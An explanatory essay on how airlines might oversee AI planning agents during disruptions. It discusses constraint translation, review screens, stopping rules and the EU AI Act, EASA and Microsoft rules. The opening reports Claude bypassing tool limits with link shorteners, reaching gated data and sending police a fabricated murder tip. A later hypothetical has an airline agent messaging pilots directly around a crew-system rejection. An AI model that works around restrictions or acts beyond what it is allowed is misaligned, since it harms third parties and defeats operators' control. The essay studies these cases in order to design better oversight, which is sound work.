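On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described several cases of unintended actions by its model Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. According to a summary by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude could not finish the task as given and went around the restriction instead of stopping.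 The tasks were ordinary ones, such as searching the web and filling in forms.

The best-known case involved a gap in the instructions. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent the police a tip claiming that it had seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

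Suppose an airline's AI agent has to find a crew for a flight from San Diego, and its instructions prohibit it from cancelling flights or breaking duty rules. The crew system rejects its first choice because the notice is too short. The instructions don't prohibit sending messages, so the agent messages the two pilots directly and asks them to come in anyway. By the time a controller sees the plan, the pilots are on their way to the airport. An optimizer could not do this, because its model doesn't include sending messages as an option.

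Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The cases can't show how often an agent will behave like this, and none came from an airline. Anthropic believes clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledges that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day. Controllers would probably do so even more often during a storm. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

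### Letting the agent write the constraints

The table's two columns have different enough strengths that it makes sense to combine them. In a combined design, the controller describes the situation in ordinary language, the agent turns the description into constraints or costs, and an optimizer finds the plan. The review *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) notes that translating operators' objectives into constraints this way can reduce the optimization work for fleet services.

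The Zurich example shows how an exchange might go. The optimizer has proposed the punctual plan, in which aircraft B flies to Vienna at noon and misses its 12:15 maintenance check, at a cost of €12,000.

1. The controller writes, "The hangar is full for the rest of the week, so B has to have its check today."
2. The agent drafts a constraint. Let $w_t$ be 1 if the check starts at time $t$ and 0 if it does not. The sentence could mean that B must keep its place in the hangar, or only that the check must end before midnight. As the check takes three and a half hours, the two versions are

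$$w_{12:15} = 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{t\,\le\,20:30} w_t = 1$$

3. The agent puts both versions to the controller in plain words. The controller chooses the first, because the mechanics go home at four.
4. The optimizer solves the problem again. The punctual plan is no longer allowed, and the cheapest remaining plan is to hold the London flight, at €17,500.
5. The agent reports that keeping the check adds €5,500 to the cost and delays London by an hour and 45 minutes. The controller can accept this, or phone the hangar once more to ask about tomorrow.

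Step 3 matters most. If the agent had chosen the second version without saying so, the optimizer would have sent B to Vienna at noon and into the hangar after it landed at 15:30. All three legs would leave on time at no extra cost and the plan would satisfy every constraint in the model, so the airline would not discover the mistake until B arrived at an empty hangar.

The controller's sentence could also mean that, with the hangar full all week, missing the check is worse than the €12,000 penalty suggests. Any penalty above €17,500 leads to the same plan as the strict constraint here, but lets the optimizer skip the check if the only alternative is to cancel flights. The controller may well prefer that option but probably wouldn't think of it unprompted.

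An agent could also help with information that doesn't fit into a constraint. In the earlier repair case, it could run the optimizer with a ready time of 16:00 and again with 20:00, and show the controller both plans. If the mechanic's message ends with "we'll know by three", the agent could suggest waiting until then, an option the optimizer leaves out.

Researchers have worked on the translation step for some time. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) surveys systems in which one agent writes the formulas, another writes the program and a third evaluates the result. In one of them, OptiMUS 0.2, checks between the agents considerably improved the resulting models. Such checks should catch a wrong sign or a forgotten variable. They may be less likely to catch a misreading of "today", because agents that use the same language model could easily misread it in the same way.

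The survey's examples also make the distinction between agents and optimizers less clear, because an agent that can write an optimization program can build its own solver during a disruption. Its plan would then satisfy all the constraints in the program, but nobody at the airline would have seen those constraints.

*From Detection to Action* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to faults in industrial plants. Language models propose a recovery plan and the control actions, and separate components simulate and validate them. A plan that fails goes back to the language model with feedback. The loop is meant to reduce human intervention while keeping the plant safe, and it suits plants that engineers can simulate well. In the Zurich case, the loop would have accepted the evening check on the first attempt, because the mechanics' working hours were not modelled.

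*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) instead has the operator of a drone team preview and approve the sub-tasks that the agents derive from a spoken or written command. A controller who sees "check B at any time before midnight" has a good chance of noticing the mistake. It would be much harder to find in a finished plan that changes 100 rotations.

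## How should people oversee AI agents that make plans?

An airline that gives its controllers a planning agent has to decide what they see before they approve a plan. The simplest choice is a short summary and an accept button. Evidence from control centres suggests several improvements, though nearly all of it comes from older software, and each improvement requires time or money.

### One plan and an accept button

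In a hypothetical case, it is 15:40 in Denver, and an airline has one standby aircraft and two flights that could use it. The aircraft for the 17:00 flight to Boise is in the hangar, and the maintenance database lists 16:30 as the end of its repair. The aircraft for the 16:45 flight to Tucson is running late and would leave 50 minutes behind schedule.

The agent proposes to send the standby aircraft to Tucson and have the Boise flight wait for the repaired aircraft. Each minute of delay costs €100 on either flight, and the repaired aircraft needs half an hour to get from the hangar to departure. The Boise pilots must take off by 18:30 to stay within their duty limit on the way back. If they can't, the airline has to cancel the round trip, which costs €90,000.

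| Repair ends | Standby to Tucson | Standby to Boise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16:30 | €0 | €5,000 |
| 17:20 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| 18:00 | €9,000 | €5,000 |
| 18:30 | €90,000 | €5,000 |

The controller sees "Both flights on time, no extra cost" above the accept button. She has other proposals waiting, so she accepts. The standby aircraft leaves for Tucson at 16:45. At 17:00 hangar staff report that an engine test will last until 18:30, and the airline cancels the Boise flight. Nobody overruled the controller, and the agent chose correctly from the data it had.

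### Correct the facts, then plan again

Even if the controller had known about the engine test, a reject button would have left her to find another plan alone. Letting her enter the fact would be more useful. She writes "not before 18:30", the agent turns this into a constraint and repeats it in plain words, and the optimizer searches again. The screen then has to show everything that changed, because the repair for Boise may have taken a crew from somewhere else.

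The two retail experiments give this limited support, since merchants raised profits when they corrected an algorithm's forecast but lowered profits when they overrode its decisions.

Each constraint needs an expiry time and the name of the person who entered it, or tomorrow's plan may still keep the aircraft in the hangar. The controller also has to wait for another search, which can take minutes on a large schedule.

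A control centre manager might reasonably worry most about misuse, since a controller who simply prefers another plan can enter pessimistic times until the software produces it. Comparing the entered times with the actual ones would expose this after a few months. When a controller has only a vague doubt, the agent should plan for both outcomes, as in the earlier repair case, and show what each plan would cost if the doubt proved wrong.

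### Show which assumptions matter

At Southwest, the crew software kept making plans from outdated records. A time stamp beside each record would have warned controllers, but a large plan depends on thousands of records, too many for anyone to check. The screen should highlight the few records that could change the decision.

Software can find them by changing one input at a time and solving again. Let $x_0$ be the recorded value, $x^*$ the value at which another plan becomes as cheap, and $s$ the typical error in such records. The safety margin is

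$$\frac{|x^*-x_0|}{s}$$

The Boise plan stops being the cheapest if the repair ends after 17:20, 50 minutes later than recorded. If repair estimates are typically wrong by an hour, the margin is about 0.8, so an ordinary error could change the decision. The late Tucson aircraft would have to arrive 50 minutes earlier than expected to change it. Arrival estimates for aircraft already in the air might be wrong by five minutes, which gives a margin of 10, so the screen can leave out the Tucson arrival time. The value of $s$ should grow with the age of the record.

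Testing 1,000 inputs at a minute each would take one computer almost 17 hours. The dual values from column generation can help people choose which inputs to try, although they are only a rough guide to large changes.

In the experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, people made better demand forecasts when they were shown which information an algorithm had used, but the result may not hold for people reviewing an agent's plan. A short list of assumptions can also give false comfort, because it contains only those that somebody has turned into data. For example, the tool in the 1994 flight-planning experiment could not display the risk that a forecast was wrong.

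### Ask for the controller's estimate first

Pilots in that experiment looked less closely at a route when the computer had already drawn it. A controller can't plan 100 rotations by hand before looking at the agent's version, but she can first say when she expects the Boise aircraft to leave the hangar. Any time after 17:20 conflicts with the agent's proposal.

Offering alternatives is less reliable, since several of the pilots came up with a better route themselves but rejected it and went back to the computer's poor one. Alternatives probably help more if they rest on different assumptions. For example, the three cheapest plans for Denver might all need the repair to end by 16:30, so choosing among them would not protect against a late repair.

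A question takes only seconds, but it may encourage people to stick to a guess, or to average it with the software's figure as Balakrishnan's participants did. The question should therefore be about a particular fact, and people should be able to answer "I don't know." In this case, that answer is a good reason to phone the hangar.

*Plan-Then-Execute*, the closest test with language-model agents, varied how much people participated, but nobody seems to have tested whether asking for a forecast first would help them.

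### Let each department check its part

At the large US airline that Feigh studied, maintenance staff had little say during major disruptions. A planning agent could make consultation faster, because the plan already lists the staff and equipment it uses. The agent can send each department only its part of the plan, with a question someone can answer quickly. For example, it could ask hangar staff "Will the Boise aircraft be out by 17:20?" instead of sending them the full plan for approval.

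Waiting for everyone is still slow. If a plan needs answers from five departments, and each replies in time in 90% of cases, the chance of getting all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

The airline therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. A change that is easy to reverse can go ahead without an answer, but someone should phone before the airline commits its only standby aircraft.

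Departments may also use the check to protect their own schedules. One way to prevent this is to have them report facts, such as having no tow truck until six, while the controller chooses between workable plans, as at Southwest. A department might have its own agent do the check, but this adds little if that agent reads the same database as the planning agent.

### Stop when plans go out of date too quickly

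At Southwest in December 2022, new cancellations kept making crew plans out of date. The earlier formula for this problem, with a planning time of $L$ minutes and an average gap of $m$ minutes between changes, also gives a stopping point. A plan has less than an even chance of being current when it is finished if

$$L > m\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,m$$

A planner that takes 40 minutes crosses this line when changes come more often than every 58 minutes. A five-minute planner crosses it when they come more often than about every seven minutes. The airline could continuously measure the planning time and the time between changes, and stop publishing new plans when the line is crossed.

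Aircraft in the air keep flying when the planner stops, so the control centre needs a fallback, such as announcing cancellations in two-hour batches while the software catches up. Before each step that is hard to reverse, an agent carrying out a plan should compare the current data with the data it planned from, and stop if an important fact has changed.

This would cancel some flights that might have flown. It could also leave staff without software when they need it most, as happened at Comair, where they had only paper to work with. A halt should therefore block new plans but leave controllers the crew records and the program that checks duty hours. The even-chance threshold is arbitrary, because a plan with one outdated leg may be better than no plan. An airline could choose a better threshold by testing different ones on records of past storms.

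### Spend review time on what is hard to undo

Suppose four controllers have to review 60 proposals in an hour. If they split their 240 minutes equally, each proposal gets four minutes. If 50 of the proposals are easy to reverse and the controllers spend one minute on each, they have 19 minutes for each of the other ten.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours available | Publish, then check a sample | Review fully, with answers from every department |
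| Minutes available | Publish and notify the controller | Approve only the step that cannot wait |

Plans from SWISS's Schedule Optimizer mostly belong in the easy column, although controllers there still decide whether to publish each one.

People have to sort the actions beforehand, since an agent that classifies its own actions could label a risky one as harmless. Small steps can also add up. Moving one reserve crew out of Denver is easy to reverse, but an agent that moves eight, one at a time, may leave the city without any. The airline could limit the total, for example by requiring a controller to approve any moves after the first two.

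### The Boise plan on a better screen

With these measures in place, the same afternoon might go as follows:

1. At 15:40 the controller gets a question about when the Boise aircraft will leave the hangar. She answers that she doesn't know.
2. The screen shows the agent's plan and the age of the 16:30 estimate, which a mechanic entered at 11:40. It adds that the plan is cheapest only if the repair ends by 17:20, and that the standby aircraft starts boarding for Tucson at 16:05. Below it is the alternative of sending the standby aircraft to Boise for €5,000, which does not depend on the repair.
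3. The agent sends questions to the hangar and the ground team. At 15:52 the hangar replies, "Engine test first. Call it half past six." The ground team does not reply.
4. The agent drafts the constraint "Not available before 18:30 today", and the controller confirms it.
5. The optimizer sends the standby aircraft to Boise and lets the Tucson flight wait.
6. The controller phones the ground team, which can load the Boise bags in time, and approves the plan at 15:58.

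The airline pays €5,000 instead of €90,000, but the example favors the screen. If the repair had been on schedule, the controller would have spent 18 minutes and interrupted a mechanic only to keep the original plan. If the hangar's estimate had been too pessimistic, the airline would have delayed the Tucson flight unnecessarily.

Suppose each such review costs €300 in staff time and delays to other decisions. The reviews pay for themselves if they prevent an €85,000 loss more than about once in every 280. On a bad day, when every decision is waiting for the same controller, each review would cost much more. No published study seems to have tested a screen like this with a planning agent.

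### Record disagreements, including the ones people lose

Alaska Airlines' route software already prompts dispatchers to explain why they reject a suggestion. A recovery system should also store the forecast behind each decision and the eventual outcome, even when the controller accepts the plan, so that the airline can run the matched-pair test.

A controller who publishes a plan only because a manager insists should be able to mark it "published on instruction". Counting these marks would give the airline direct evidence of whether managers are overruling people with better information.

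A plan can contain dozens of changes, so controllers would need to write one note per plan rather than per change. Fear of blame is a bigger problem. If managers use the notes to rank staff, controllers may accept bad plans to avoid explaining themselves, or write "operational reasons" every time. Keeping the notes out of performance reviews would help, and NASA's confidential safety reports are a precedent.

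### Keep enough people who can work without it

Comair had 1,100 flights a day, and its paper backup covered seven of them. A realistic backup starts by cutting the schedule to a size people can manage by hand. Suppose that in a storm, every 100 scheduled flights produce six broken crew schedules an hour, and 30 people can each repair two an hour by hand. They can keep up with a schedule of 1,000 flights. If an airline with 3,000 flights lost its software, it would have to cut two-thirds of them, and it could choose which ones before the storm.

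The backup staff need practice too. An airline could run one quiet shift a month without the agent and accept somewhat worse plans on that shift. It could save on salaries by training people from other departments, as Southwest did.

Critics could reasonably answer that the airline would prevent more cancellations by spending the money on more reliable software. Practice on a quiet shift is also poor preparation for a blizzard. Exercises based on recordings of past storms would be more realistic, though they take longer to prepare.

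### What laws and guidelines require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and decide not to use the system. The text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal also requires a stop button, or a similar procedure, that halts the system in a safe state.

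These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

It is unclear how many airline agents Article 14 will cover. The high-risk areas include employment, so an agent that assigns duties to crew members might count as high-risk, depending on how it makes the assignments. An agent that only moves aircraft probably would not.

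*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on AI providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The flight-planning experiment supports this criticism, because pilots examined the first case differently depending on which version of the tool they had. A general warning about automation bias would not have helped them know where to look.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, the European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" At Southwest in 2022, the role was unrealistic because schedules broke faster than crew schedulers could repair them by hand.

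EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1) from AI that decides or acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2). It published guidance on Level 2, which it calls human-AI teaming, in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). A newer draft (EASA, 2026) adds Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent. Jeppesen ForeFlight's agents are at Level 1 while they only make recommendations, but an airline might move them to Level 2 by changing a setting.

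Binding aviation rules for AI are still some way off. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. The specifications may have little effect on recovery plans, because EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk, and a plan can strand 300 passengers in Denver and still be safe.

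Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, sets rules for the model itself. A model must fail a task that it could complete only by meaningfully violating the code (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). It must also stay within the limits its operator has set, and any agents it delegates work to must observe at least the same limits (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*).

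Under the draft code, the agent in the earlier San Diego example should report that it found no crew instead of messaging two pilots directly. An airline would need that report early, because it would still have time to find other pilots at 18:00 but not at 20:10.

The draft also requires an agreed stopping condition for autonomous work and requires the model to show operations with lasting effects before it runs them. Text in files, web pages and messages from other AI systems has no authority by default. An agent that reads maintenance messages should therefore use "half past six" as information, but should not cancel a flight because a message contains an instruction to do so. Maintenance control can ground an aircraft, however, so the airline must specify whose instructions the agent should follow and on which matters.

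| Measure | Article 14 | EASA's 2026 conference paper | Microsoft's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override or stop the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address over-reliance | Yes, through awareness | Yes | Not reported |
| Match effort to risk | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Show lasting actions first | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Correct a fact and plan again | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not reported |

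Microsoft does not yet use the draft code to train its models. The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not others it hosts. Hennis, who works for an AI governance consultancy, advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, not as a control. An airline would still have to test whether an agent actually stops.

### Where airlines are a poor guide

Controllers are trained, few in number, and work among colleagues they can ask. In the United States, they work beside dispatchers who share legal responsibility for each flight. Someone who has an agent plan a holiday or reorganize a company's files may be doing it alone and for the first time, with no legal duty to check anything.

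Some of the measures depend on these advantages. A private user has no maintenance department to consult and may be using an agent because they can't do the task by hand. A controller could record hundreds of repair forecasts in a year, but a person who uses an agent twice a month will never have enough notes to learn when their doubts are worth acting on. The agent's developer could pool records from many users, though the tasks might be too different to compare.

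Airlines also have an unusually precise way to judge a plan. The Boise screen could calculate the 17:20 limit because every plan had a cost. An agent that drafts a marketing campaign has no comparable measure, so it can describe its assumptions but can't easily work out which one would change the decision if it were wrong.

Overseeing an agent may be easier in other work than in a control centre. A programmer can often undo an agent's changes to code in seconds, so approving every step would waste time. A traveller booking their own trip knows whether they would mind a night in Denver, while a controller has to guess this for thousands of passengers.

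Unlike older recovery software, an agent may fill in the approval screen for its own plan, so the reviewer relies on it for both the plan and the warnings about the plan. A separate program should therefore read the time stamps and record the actions. Private users can get some of this protection from limits outside the agent's control, such as a bank card that blocks payments above €500 even if the owner has approved a bad plan.
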